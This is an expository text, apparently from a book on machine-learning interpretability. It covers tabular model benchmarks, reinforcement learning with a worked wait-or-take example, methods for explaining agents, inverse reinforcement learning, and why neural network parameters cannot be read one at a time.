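A benchmark with stronger competitors gives less favourable results. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 datasets that represent realistic prediction tasks from 1,053 and ran 16 kinds of model on them. For most kinds, they tried about 200 settings and combined the best ones into an ensemble. They ranked the results with Elo ratings, as in chess. Ensembles of neural networks came first and second, at 1569 and 1552, followed by an ensemble of boosted trees at 1532. The benchmark also included an EBM and linear models, but none of these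 was among the fourteen highest-rated entries.

Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size, so this ranking does not mean that readable models are far behind. The top entry would beat the third on only about 55% of datasets. It would beat one implementation of boosted trees at default settings on about 69%, but it trains for nearly a thousand times as long. The gaps between the leaders are therefore small, and a lender might well give up that much accuracy for a model it can check. But the gaps still exist, and some of the earlier ties may have occurred because nobody had got the best possible performance out of the black boxes.

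The best networks in TabArena equalled or beat boosted trees once the researchers had tuned and combined the networks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still reports the common rule of thumb that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tables. It also reports that additive models remain competitive, particularly on small datasets, but lose where complicated interactions dominate. On TabArena's small datasets, TabPFNv2, a network already trained on other tables, did best. It takes the user's whole training table as part of its input and predicts without fitting its parameters to that table. It could handle only 33 of the 51 datasets, but *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' own report on its successor, covers all 51, with up to 100,000 rows.

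If such models spread, reading parameters will become harder in a new way. A bank that uses one has no coefficient for missed payments, because the developers fixed the model's parameters before seeing any data on the bank's customers.

Someone who wants a readable model still has to choose which kind to use. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did best, and properties of the data helped to predict which method would win. In classification, the ranking of methods was not stable, and the same properties gave no useful guidance. Methods that search for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train. A lender therefore has to fit several readable models and a strong black box to its own records, compare them on test data, and express the difference in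 performance as a number of loans. If the black box would avoid three more defaults per thousand loans, the managers can decide whether that is worth being unable to say why they refused someone.

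## Fitting a policy for a sequence of decisions and explaining its actions

Reinforcement learning is for choices where each action affects the later ones. For example, a courier who takes the order for the station first will be in a different place when the next order arrives than if they had taken another order. By contrast, a bank's refusal of one applicant does not change who applies next.

The smallest complete example has two options and an *agent*, a system that chooses actions. The agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or wait one step and take 3.

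The *state* is the information the agent has about its situation when it chooses, here "start" or "later". The available *actions* are taking or waiting at the start, and only taking later. Each action brings a *reward*, which is 1 for taking at the start, 0 for waiting and 3 for taking later. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the *discount* once for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, waiting and then taking has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while taking at the start has a return of 1.

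A *policy* gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A *value* is an expected return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from following a given policy from state s onwards, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which reviews more than 250 papers, gives these definitions. The formal name for such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

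People choose the discount, as the bank's managers chose their threshold. With a discount of 0.3, waiting would have a return of only 0.9, and the best policy would be to take the reward of 1 immediately.

Unlike the rent records, the agent's experience contains no correct answers to copy. The agent receives a reward only for the actions it takes, and those actions also determine which data it gets. An agent that always takes the reward of 1 never reaches the later state, so its experience never includes the reward of 3. An agent that does get the 3 receives it one step after the decision that led to it, so training has to credit the earlier decision for the later reward. In chess, the delay between the decisive move and the win may be forty moves.

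### Q-learning on the wait-or-take problem

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate of Q for every action in every state and corrects it after every step:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount and α is the learning rate, which can be 0.5. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is a new estimate of the return. With α = 0.5, the rule moves the old estimate halfway towards the new one.

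Suppose the agent has taken the reward of 1 so often that its estimate for that action has settled at 1. It has never waited, so the other two estimates are still 0. If it always chose the action with the highest estimate, it would never find the reward of 3. Q-learning therefore needs exploration, and a common method is to choose a random action in a small share of cases. The table shows what happens in episodes where the agent waits.

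| Episodes with waiting | Value of waiting, at the start | Value of taking, one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 2.81 |

In the first episode the agent receives the 3, but the value of waiting stays at 0 because the later state still had a value of 0 when the agent entered it. In the second, the new estimate for waiting is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and the value moves halfway there from 0, to 0.675. In the third, the estimate is 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.025, and the value moves halfway again, to 1.35. This exceeds the value of taking, which is 1, so from then on the agent waits even when it isn't choosing at random. The value of waiting continues to rise towards 2.7, and that of the later state towards 3. With forty steps between an action and its reward, this procedure would need about forty episodes before the action got any credit.

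The entries in the table are parameters, and each correction is one step of gradient descent on half the squared gap between the old estimate and the fresh one. Unlike when fitting the rent line, the target changes during training, because the fresh estimate depends on the current parameters. Chess and video games have far too many states for a table. A *deep Q-network* replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the state as input and outputs a value for each action.

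### The policy gradient on the same choice

A second family of methods adjusts the policy directly and needs no table of values. Let the log-odds of waiting be a single parameter θ, which gives the probability of waiting, p, as in logistic regression. With θ = 0, the agent waits half the time. The *policy gradient* update after an episode is:

θ increases by step size × return × (1 − p) if the agent waited

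θ decreases by step size × return × p if the agent took the 1

This is the logistic-regression update from the previous section, with the agent's own action in place of the correct answer and the return as a weight. Suppose the agent waits, collects a return of 2.7 and uses a step size of 0.1. Then θ rises by 0.1 × 2.7 × 0.5 = 0.135, and the probability of waiting rises from 0.5 to 0.534.

If the agent had taken the 1 instead, θ would have fallen by 0.05 and the probability of waiting would have dropped to 0.488. Every positive return makes the action before it more likely, even if that action was the worse one. Waiting still becomes more likely in the long run because its updates are larger. At p = 0.5 the two updates average +0.0425 per episode, which equals the step size times the slope of the expected return, 2.7p + 1(1 − p), with respect to θ. The method is therefore gradient descent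 with the sign reversed, so that training increases the expected return. Subtracting the average return of 1.85 from each return stops the two updates from opposing each other. Waiting then counts as +0.85 and taking as −0.85, and θ rises by 0.0425 after either.

Fitting a policy is therefore also parameter optimisation. As in the rent example, people choose the objective, the step size and when to stop. If someone stopped Q-learning after the second episode of waiting, the agent would still take the reward of 1.

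### What a value explains

The input and the parameters fully explain a rent prediction. The agent always has the same input at the start, and it waits because of a reward that comes later. Explaining an action therefore requires the expected later rewards as well as the present input.

A readable policy does not explain why an agent acts as it does. Saulières counts 54 works that train a policy in a readable form, such as rules or a decision tree, and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque policy. The complete rule for this agent is "at the start, wait", which predicts every choice the agent will make but gives no reason for any of them.

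The simplest explanation of an action is a *value read-out*, which lists the Q-values of the available actions, such as 2.7 for waiting and 1 for taking. This is faithful for a Q-learning agent because the agent chooses the action with the larger Q-value. But Q-values are estimates, and they can be wrong. After the second episode, the read-out is 0.675 for waiting and 1 for taking, so it correctly explains why the agent takes the 1 but underestimates the value of waiting. Q-values also reflect past rewards. If someone freezes the table after training and then removes the reward of 3, the agent keeps waiting for it, and the Q-value for waiting remains 2.7.

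Agents trained with a policy gradient may have no such numbers. After the update above, the agent's only parameter is θ = 0.135, and nobody could recover the 2.7 from it. Many systems train a value function alongside the policy, but the policy chooses the action and the value function mainly guides training. If the value function's output is used as the explanation, the explanation comes from a second model rather than the one that chose the action, and Rudin's objection to such explanations applies.

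Even a correct value does not show which future the agent is heading for. A return of 2.7 could come from an immediate reward of 2.7 or from a reward of 3 discounted by one step. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) has the agent learn, alongside its values, a map that predicts which states it will visit after each action. In a small taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes, where ordinary Q-learning would have given only two similar numbers. The maps have a mathematical guarantee when the agent uses a table, but they are only approximate when it uses a neural network.

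### Splitting the reward into parts

Rewards often have several sources, and a single value adds them all up. Suppose the 3 in the example consists of a payment of 4 and a penalty of 1 for lateness. *Reward decomposition* keeps a separate Q-value for each type of reward and chooses by their sum:

| Action | Payment | Lateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.6 | −0.9 | 2.7 |
| Take now | 1 | 0 | 1 |

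The agent waits because the extra 2.6 in payment outweighs the 0.9 in lateness. The parts always add up to the value the agent uses, so this explanation does not approximate the choice. But designers have to split the reward into meaningful types before training, which works better for payments and penalties than for a bare "won" or "lost".

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University who had no background in AI. The agent in their strategy game attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points, and learned from six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. At each point participants predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did. The first group got no explanation. The second saw reward bars, which show the separate Q-values for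 each action, and the third saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the output. The fourth saw both.

Afterwards, all the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen none (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, they found that reward bars improved scores (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

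But no group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the session. At three of the decision points, the group that saw both explanations was the least accurate and the group that saw neither was the most accurate, apparently because the simple guess happened to be right and the extra information led people away from it. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. An explanation that helps someone describe an agent may therefore do little to help them predict its next move.

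The reward bars showed large expected penalties for harming friendly forts, even for actions that attacked enemies, although the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend when it had another option. The researchers traced this to the training method, SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but estimates values based on what the agent actually does next, including random exploration. During training the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random, and the values still reflected this after the exploration stopped. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen reward bars. Watching the agent play would hardly have revealed it, because the faulty values did not change the agent's actions in those games.

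*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also reports a substantial benefit from decomposition, whereas an earlier study with a similar design had found little benefit from saliency maps. The paper's explanation is that the agent learns the decomposed values in training and uses them to choose actions, while a saliency map is produced afterwards and may not reflect how the agent chose. The two results come from separate studies, so other differences between them could have contributed.

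### Why this action and not that one

The reward bars are most useful in pairs, with one set for the action the agent took and one for an alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Hilton: "Every *why* question thus has an implicit *rather than* built into it." Someone who asks why a car took road A usually wants to know why it did not take another road, and the answer may be that the other road is slower. A *contrastive explanation* names the alternative and gives only the difference between the two. In the wait-or-take problem, the difference is that waiting brings 1.7 more reward.

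The same action can need different explanations for different people. A pizza customer may ask why the courier went to the station rather than to her, while the manager may ask why the courier went anywhere rather than waiting for a second order. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) suggests that most people asking such questions care about each action's expected outcomes and whether the agent rates them as good or bad. Answering them requires a prediction of outcomes as well as a value, which the maps in the taxi game provide.

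An experiment gives reason for caution about contrastive explanations, even though they sound natural. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) taught participants a simple policy for moving through a maze, attributed to "Alice", and then described other policies as decision trees. A complete tree gave an action at every endpoint, while a contrastive tree had some endpoints that read "same as Alice". Participants had to predict the agent's next move.

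Complete trees worked better on at least one measure, such as response time or perceived difficulty, when they were the same size as the contrastive tree or smaller. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, there was no significant difference. Forgetting does not seem to be the cause, since 98% of participants could apply Alice's policy when asked. More likely, looking up a second policy in one's head takes about as much effort as a shorter tree saves. The researchers excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with such puzzles. The results also concern whole policies, and readers have much less to remember when an explanation contrasts two actions in one situation.

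When several agents act at once, an explanation of one agent's actions has to cover the other agents too. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study in which people watched four agents on a search-and-rescue map and answered questions about when a task would happen. Participants predicted more accurately with explanations that included the dependencies between agents and marked what was uncertain than with a baseline that described each agent alone.

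### Stories about Atari agents

Researchers commonly watch an agent play, look at its saliency maps and say what the agent is trying to do. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how well the evidence supports such explanations. In 11 papers they found 46 claims about Atari game agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a further experiment.

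The three researchers then ran the experiments themselves on agents they had trained. They used versions of the games in which they could move objects or change the score, so the agent still saw a proper game screen. Saliency methods typically blur or mask pixels instead, which can produce pictures that never occur in play.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents trained on the game are often said to learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball into it, and the saliency map highlights the area around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and mirrored the whole scene, and the highlight did not reliably follow. The agent may still have learned something narrower, about a tunnel in one particular place.

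In *Amidar*, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, reset it occasionally, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. All four interventions changed the agent's rewards, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, even though a human player could ignore it. It did not show how the score mattered or which changes would harm the agent's play.

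The third story, based on a pattern people thought they saw in the pictures, was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. Even before any intervention, the researchers found no meaningful relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency over 1,000 frames. Moving the enemies made no difference either.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but cannot confirm them. Their evidence shows that it is easy to produce a saliency map and a plausible explanation to go with it, so anyone who offers them should say which change to the game would prove the explanation wrong. The evidence comes from two games and one kind of agent, so it doesn't show that most published explanations of this kind are false.

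### Checking explanations against the agent

Recent work has turned this advice into standard tests. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one in which researchers disrupt the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. Disrupting the uncritical ones should have little effect. A large gap between the two results shows that the explanation identified the moments that matter, but not whether its stated reasons are right.

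Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, also test the reasons given for an agent's actions. They trained three agents in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. One got extra reward for diamonds, another got extra reward for a full inventory, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. In 41 situations, a language model then answered questions about the agents, such as why one makes a pickaxe instead of a sword. To score each answer, the researchers had a second language model derive from it five predictions of what the agent would do if the situation changed in a specified way. They then made the changes, ran the agent and counted the correct predictions.

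An ordinary language model scored 0.14, although its answers got 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance. Giving it explanation tools, including a method that scores each input variable, raised the score only to between 0.17 and 0.18, and asking it to reflect on its own draft left the score at 0.18. The score rose to 0.46 when the system split each draft into separate claims and tested the doubtful ones on the agent. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a pickaxe to get iron, the system could remove the iron from the scene and check whether the agent still made the pickaxe.

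The score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements were true. Each explanation is tested with its own questions, and these may be easier for an explanation that claims less. The comparison is still useful because the three agents play the same game but were rewarded for different things. General knowledge of Crafter is enough to write a convincing answer about any of them, but not to predict what a particular one will do.

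In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) try to show an agent's overall strategy, using MicroRTS, a simplified war game. Experts first choose quantities a person can follow, such as the number of workers or enemy barracks. For each pair of quantities, a statistical model estimates how raising one affects the next change in the other, with the rest held constant. The program draws an arrow wherever the effect is clearly different from zero, and the arrows form a map of the strategy.

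Participants in a small expert study found the map useful for inspecting strategies. Reading its arrows as causes assumes that the chosen quantities include everything relevant, which looks doubtful in MicroRTS. The armies' positions affect losses on both sides, but the quantities only count units. An arrow might therefore reflect the armies' positions, much as the rent line's slope for rooms reflected floor area.

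Researchers have not yet settled on a way to organise this work. Saulières sorts methods by what they explain (a whole policy, one sequence of actions or a single action) and notes that earlier surveys used incompatible schemes. The question a person has is a better guide to choosing a method than these categories are. A value read-out or a contrast suits one surprising action, but someone who wants to know what an agent will do next month needs to test the policy itself.

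### Explaining an agent by its goal

The agent waits for a later reward of 3, but it would also wait for 1.2 or 50. Waiting is better whenever 0.9 times the later reward exceeds 1, so the later reward only has to be above about 1.11. The shortest explanation of the agent's choice is that it waits because it is after the 3. People often explain each other this way, and it seems especially apt for a system trained to maximise something. But someone who sees just the choice can infer only that the later reward is above the 1.11 threshold.

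Working out a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the complete set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state: in every state, the chosen action must lead to next states with at least as high an expected value as any other action would. This is a list of inequalities, and infinitely many rewards usually satisfy it. Doubling every reward changes nothing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it "explains" any policy at all. (In the wait-or-take problem, where an episode can end early, the constant has to be zero.)

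An algorithm that must return one reward therefore needs a further rule. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. If rewards were capped at 10 and the margin were the only criterion, such a rule would set the agent's later reward to 10. The rule makes the answer unique but adds no evidence about the agent.

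Agents that sometimes choose the worse option reveal more about their rewards. Suppose the log-odds of waiting equal the difference between the two values, 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, so that the agent waits in 85% of episodes. An observer who knows this rule, the discount and the immediate reward of 1 can work backwards from that frequency to find that the delayed reward is exactly 3. This is the standard model in the modern literature. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that economists have long used the same model to infer what workers or shoppers prefer. Economists attribute the occasional odd choice to passing influences they cannot observe, whereas machine-learning researchers attribute it to a built-in bonus for varied behaviour. Both accounts predict the same choices, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour which is right either.

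Even this model leaves a gap if the observer does not know any of the rewards in advance. Compare two agents:

| | Reward for waiting | Reward for taking later | Return from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Agent B | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.7 |

Both get 1 for taking at once, and both wait in 85% of episodes. No amount of watching them in this problem will tell them apart, although one would naturally describe A as patient and B as enjoying the wait. The change from A to B is an example of *potential shaping*, which gives each state a number, adds the discounted number to the reward on entering the state and subtracts the full number on leaving it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a broad class of problems, that behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward only up to such shaping and changes in situations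 that never arise.

To tell A from B, the observer has to change something, such as removing the later reward. A should then take the 1 and B should go on waiting, provided that each has a chance to adapt. Changing the discount also works. At 0.5, the value of waiting falls to 1.5 for A, which then waits in 62% of episodes, while B stays at 85%. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that, for agents that choose in this noisy way, behaviour under two different discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. A developer can retrain an agent with another discount, but cannot do the same to a doctor or a driver.

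All these results assume that the observer has the right theory of how rewards lead to actions. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that most algorithms use one of three simple theories, all of which treat behaviour as optimal apart from some noise, and that this is usually wrong for people. A small error in the theory can greatly change the inferred reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0.3 takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 3 one step later, because the later reward is worth only 0.9 to it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the later reward is at most 1.11. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity each standard theory leaves, and how far real behaviour can depart from the theory before the inferred reward goes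 wrong.

Inferring an artificial agent's reward can be useful even though its developer can look up the training reward, because outsiders often can't, and the agent may have learned to pursue something other than what was rewarded. Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models trained with human feedback. *IR³* (2026) trains a reward model to pick out the trained model's answer from among answers by its untrained predecessor, and acknowledges that several rewards could produce the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the range of possible rewards by building failures into the fitting procedure. A reward inferred this way is a hypothesis about the model, just as "the agent is after the 3" is a hypothesis about the agent. Anyone who wants to rely on it should test the model in a situation where a rival reward would lead to a different answer.

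## Why a neural network's parameters cannot be read one by one

The rent line, the loan formula and the agent that could wait or take each had one to three parameters, few enough to discuss one by one. A neural network repeats the same simple arithmetic many times, and the effect of each parameter depends on the others. Two neurons are enough to show the difficulty.

### Neurons and layers

A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The multipliers are its *weights* and the constant is its *bias*, and both are parameters. Logistic regression is a single neuron whose non-linear function turns log-odds into a probability. Many larger networks use a simpler function called *relu*, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

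relu(z) = max(0, z)

The word "neuron" comes from a 1943 model of the biological cell, but modern language processing no longer draws on the biology (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024).

Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a *layer*, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the non-linear function, several layers could compute only what a single layer can. For example, if one layer computes 3x + 1 and the next doubles that and subtracts 5, the result is 6x − 3, which a single weighted sum could produce.

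A staircase light is controlled by a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, no weighted sum a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ with a cut-off can reproduce this rule. The sum's values for "both down" and "both up" add up to 2a + b + c, and so do its values for the two cases with one switch up. But to reproduce the rule, the first two values would have to be below the cut-off and the other two above it, so the totals would have to differ. A logistic regression therefore cannot learn this rule, however much data it has.

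Two neurons and a final weighted sum can do it, in more than one way. Here is a *counting network*:

output = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Its "total" neuron, relu(x₁ + x₂), counts the switches that are up. Its "excess" neuron, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), responds only to what goes beyond one, and subtracting it twice brings the output back to zero when both are up. A *comparing network* measures instead how far each switch is above the other:

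output = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

| Switches | Counting network: neurons | Output | Comparing network: neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

### Passing gradients backwards

A person can choose these weights by hand, but larger networks have to learn theirs by gradient descent. That requires a gradient for every parameter, including those in early layers, which affect the output only through later layers. *Backpropagation* finds the gradients by starting at the output and working back one layer at a time.

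Suppose the counting network is correct except that the excess neuron has an output weight of −1 instead of −2. With both switches up, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0. The loss is the squared error, so the gradient at the output is twice the error, which is 2. Multiplying this by each neuron's output gives the gradients of the output weights, 4 for the total neuron and 2 for the excess neuron. Multiplying it by the output weights (1 and −1) gives the gradients at the neurons, 2 and −2. A relu passes its gradient back unchanged if its sum was positive and blocks it if the sum was negative. Both sums are positive and both inputs are 1, so every input weight and bias in the total neuron has a gradient of 2, and every one in the excess neuron has a gradient of −2.

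One step of size 0.05 against these gradients moves the output for this case from 1 to −0.07. It also makes the output wrong for the cases with one switch up, where it drops from 1 to 0.42, and later steps have to correct this. The average loss over the four cases still falls, from 0.25 to 0.17.

A single backward pass computes the gradients of all the parameters at once. Changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the network would take one run per parameter.

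The gradient of −2 means that training raises the excess neuron's incoming weights even though the output is already too high, because the neuron's output weight is negative. If the output weight were positive, the same error would lower the incoming weights.

### What a single weight means

In the counting network, the weight from the first switch is 1 in both neurons, but one of these weights raises the output and the other lowers it. Their combined effect changes with the position of the second switch, because flipping the first switch up adds 1 to the output if the second is down and subtracts 1 if it is up. In the loan model, by contrast, a missed payment changed the odds by the same factor for every applicant. The effect of a weight of 1 in the counting network depends on the biases, the output weights and the position of the other switch.

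A network's behaviour does not show how it works either. No test on the four cases in the training data could tell the comparing network from the counting network. "The light is on because the two switches differ" is a faithful explanation of the comparing network, but it sounds just as plausible for the counting network, even though that network never compares anything.

New inputs can distinguish the two networks. If the owner replaces the switches with dimmers and sets both halfway, the counting network gives 1 and the comparing network gives 0. Neither output is wrong, because the original task didn't specify an answer for half settings. The two networks still agree whenever at least one dimmer is fully up or fully down, whatever the position of the other. A tester who kept one dimmer at the end of its range and moved only the other could collect a thousand matching outputs and wrongly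 conclude that the networks were the same. Large trained networks can also agree on familiar data and give different outputs on new inputs.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron relu networks on this problem by gradient descent from random parameters and obtained six distinct solutions. The six fall into two families, which compute different functions. Someone who saw only the training data and one finished network could not tell why it belonged to one family rather than the other, which is a small case of training opacity.

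The table seems to support looking at the neurons' activity instead of the weights. The counting network's neurons respond identically to the two cases with one switch up, while the comparing network's neurons respond identically to "both down" and "both up". Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare systems by checking which inputs produce similar activity.

But the method can mislead. Adding a third neuron, relu(x₁ + x₂), with an output weight of zero to the comparing network makes the network's activity separate "both up" from "both down" without changing its output for any input. Theiss and colleagues found that larger networks computing the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity, and that networks computing different functions can have highly correlated ones. Their partial remedy is to choose the smallest weights that produce a given function.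 Under certain conditions, this leaves only one pattern of similarity, in which each neuron's activity counts according to its contribution to the output. Penalties on large weights during training push networks towards these smallest weights, but a downloaded network may not have reached them.

### Reordering and rescaling

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, changes the list of parameters but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and for a layer of a hundred the number of ways has 158 digits. A neuron's position in the list, such as "neuron 37", therefore has no meaning outside its own network.

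The size of a weight is just as arbitrary in a relu network. Multiply the excess neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, divide its output weight by 10, and the network computes the same function as before:

output = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 0.2 × relu(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

A reader who assumed that larger weights matter more would now think the excess neuron matters far more than the total neuron. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free scaling factor for every neuron in a layer, in addition to the reorderings. Reordering works with any non-linear function, but scaling fails for S-shaped ones such as tanh. These have a different symmetry, described in the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). Because tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z), flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron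 leaves the output unchanged, so even the sign of a weight has no meaning on its own.

The parameters of *transformers*, the networks behind today's language models, can change in even more ways without changing the output. Transformers have *attention* layers, which decide how much each piece of a text should draw on the others by multiplying a "query" computed from one piece by a "key" computed from another. A query weight of 3 and a key weight of 4 give the same result as weights of 6 and 2, because only the product, 12, matters. Real queries and keys are long lists of numbers, and Zhao and colleagues show that one can mix the entries of the queries in any reversible way without changing the result, as long as one changes the keys to match.

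These symmetries, like the duplicated column of rooms in the rent data, are a nuisance but not the main problem. Someone could remove them by sorting the neurons by a fixed rule and rescaling each one to a standard size. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites a proof by Rolnick and Kording that, under certain conditions, reordering and scaling are the only ways to change a ReLU network's parameters without changing its behaviour. Under those conditions, the sorted and rescaled list would be unique, but the effect of each weight would still depend on all the others.

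### From nine parameters to a trillion

The counting network has nine parameters, including two biases of zero. A small network that recognises handwritten digits might pass the brightness of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels to 100 neurons, whose outputs go to 10 final neurons, one per digit. The first layer has 784 × 100 weights and 100 biases, and the second has 100 × 10 weights and 10 biases, for a total of 79,510 parameters. Classifying one image by hand takes 79,400 multiplications, which at ten seconds each would take about nine days without a break.

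*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) puts the largest networks of its day at over 100 billion parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. At one parameter per second, a person would need 22 hours to read the digit classifier's parameters and about 32,000 years to read Kimi K2's.

Roberts and Yaida, who approach networks as physicists, see their size as a reason for optimism. Nobody explains a steam engine molecule by molecule, and the laws of heat and pressure are simple because there are so many molecules. Roberts and Yaida hope for similarly simple laws of deep learning. They argue that we already fully know how a network computes its output, since people wrote the rules for its neurons, and that the open question is why it computes one particular function and not another.

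The comparison is a good argument against reading parameters one by one, but it gives only limited reason to expect explanations. Roberts and Yaida acknowledge that a network's useful output depends on the particular values that training gave its parameters. Laws about large networks in general might well predict how fast such networks learn, but they would hardly explain why a particular network refused an applicant a loan.

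### A language model as classifier and as policy

*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) defines language modelling as predicting the next word in a sequence, an idea that is decades old. Current models predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and each token in the vocabulary is a class.

After the text "The pizza is", the last layer of a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens might give "late" a score of 2, "hot" a score of 1 and "blue" a score of −2. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total, which gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the training text continues with "hot", the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.265, or about 1.33. The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the outcome, as in the loan model, so it is 0.72 for "late", −0.73 for "hot" and 0.01 for "blue".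 Backpropagation carries these three numbers back through all the layers. Nobody has to label the examples, because the next token in the text is the right class.

A model trained only in this way continues text as its writer might have. To get useful answers, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities are the policy. The reward often comes only at the end of an answer. It may be 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem, or a score from a second model that imitates human raters' preferences.

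In the simplest version, the update is the policy gradient from the wait-or-take problem. Suppose the model picks "hot" and the finished answer earns 0.6 more than average. The scores then move as they did in the first stage, except that the model's own token replaces the author's and every change is multiplied by 0.6. Every other token in the answer gets the same factor, whether or not it helped, so it takes many answers for the updates to favour the useful tokens.

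Such a model may write "hot" because people often write it in that context, because answers containing it tended to receive higher rewards in training, or both. Both stages adjust the same parameters, and a parameter's final value doesn't show how much each stage contributed. A developer who kept a copy of the parameters from before the second stage can subtract them from the final ones, but the result is another list of a trillion numbers, which is no easier to read than the first.

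### Opacity is not secrecy

Secrecy and complexity can both make a system a black box, but they require different remedies. A court order could force the disclosure of a secret program such as COMPAS, but it would not help explain an open-weight language model, because the developer has already published all its parameters. Many commercial models are both secret and complex, so publishing their parameters would remove only the secrecy.

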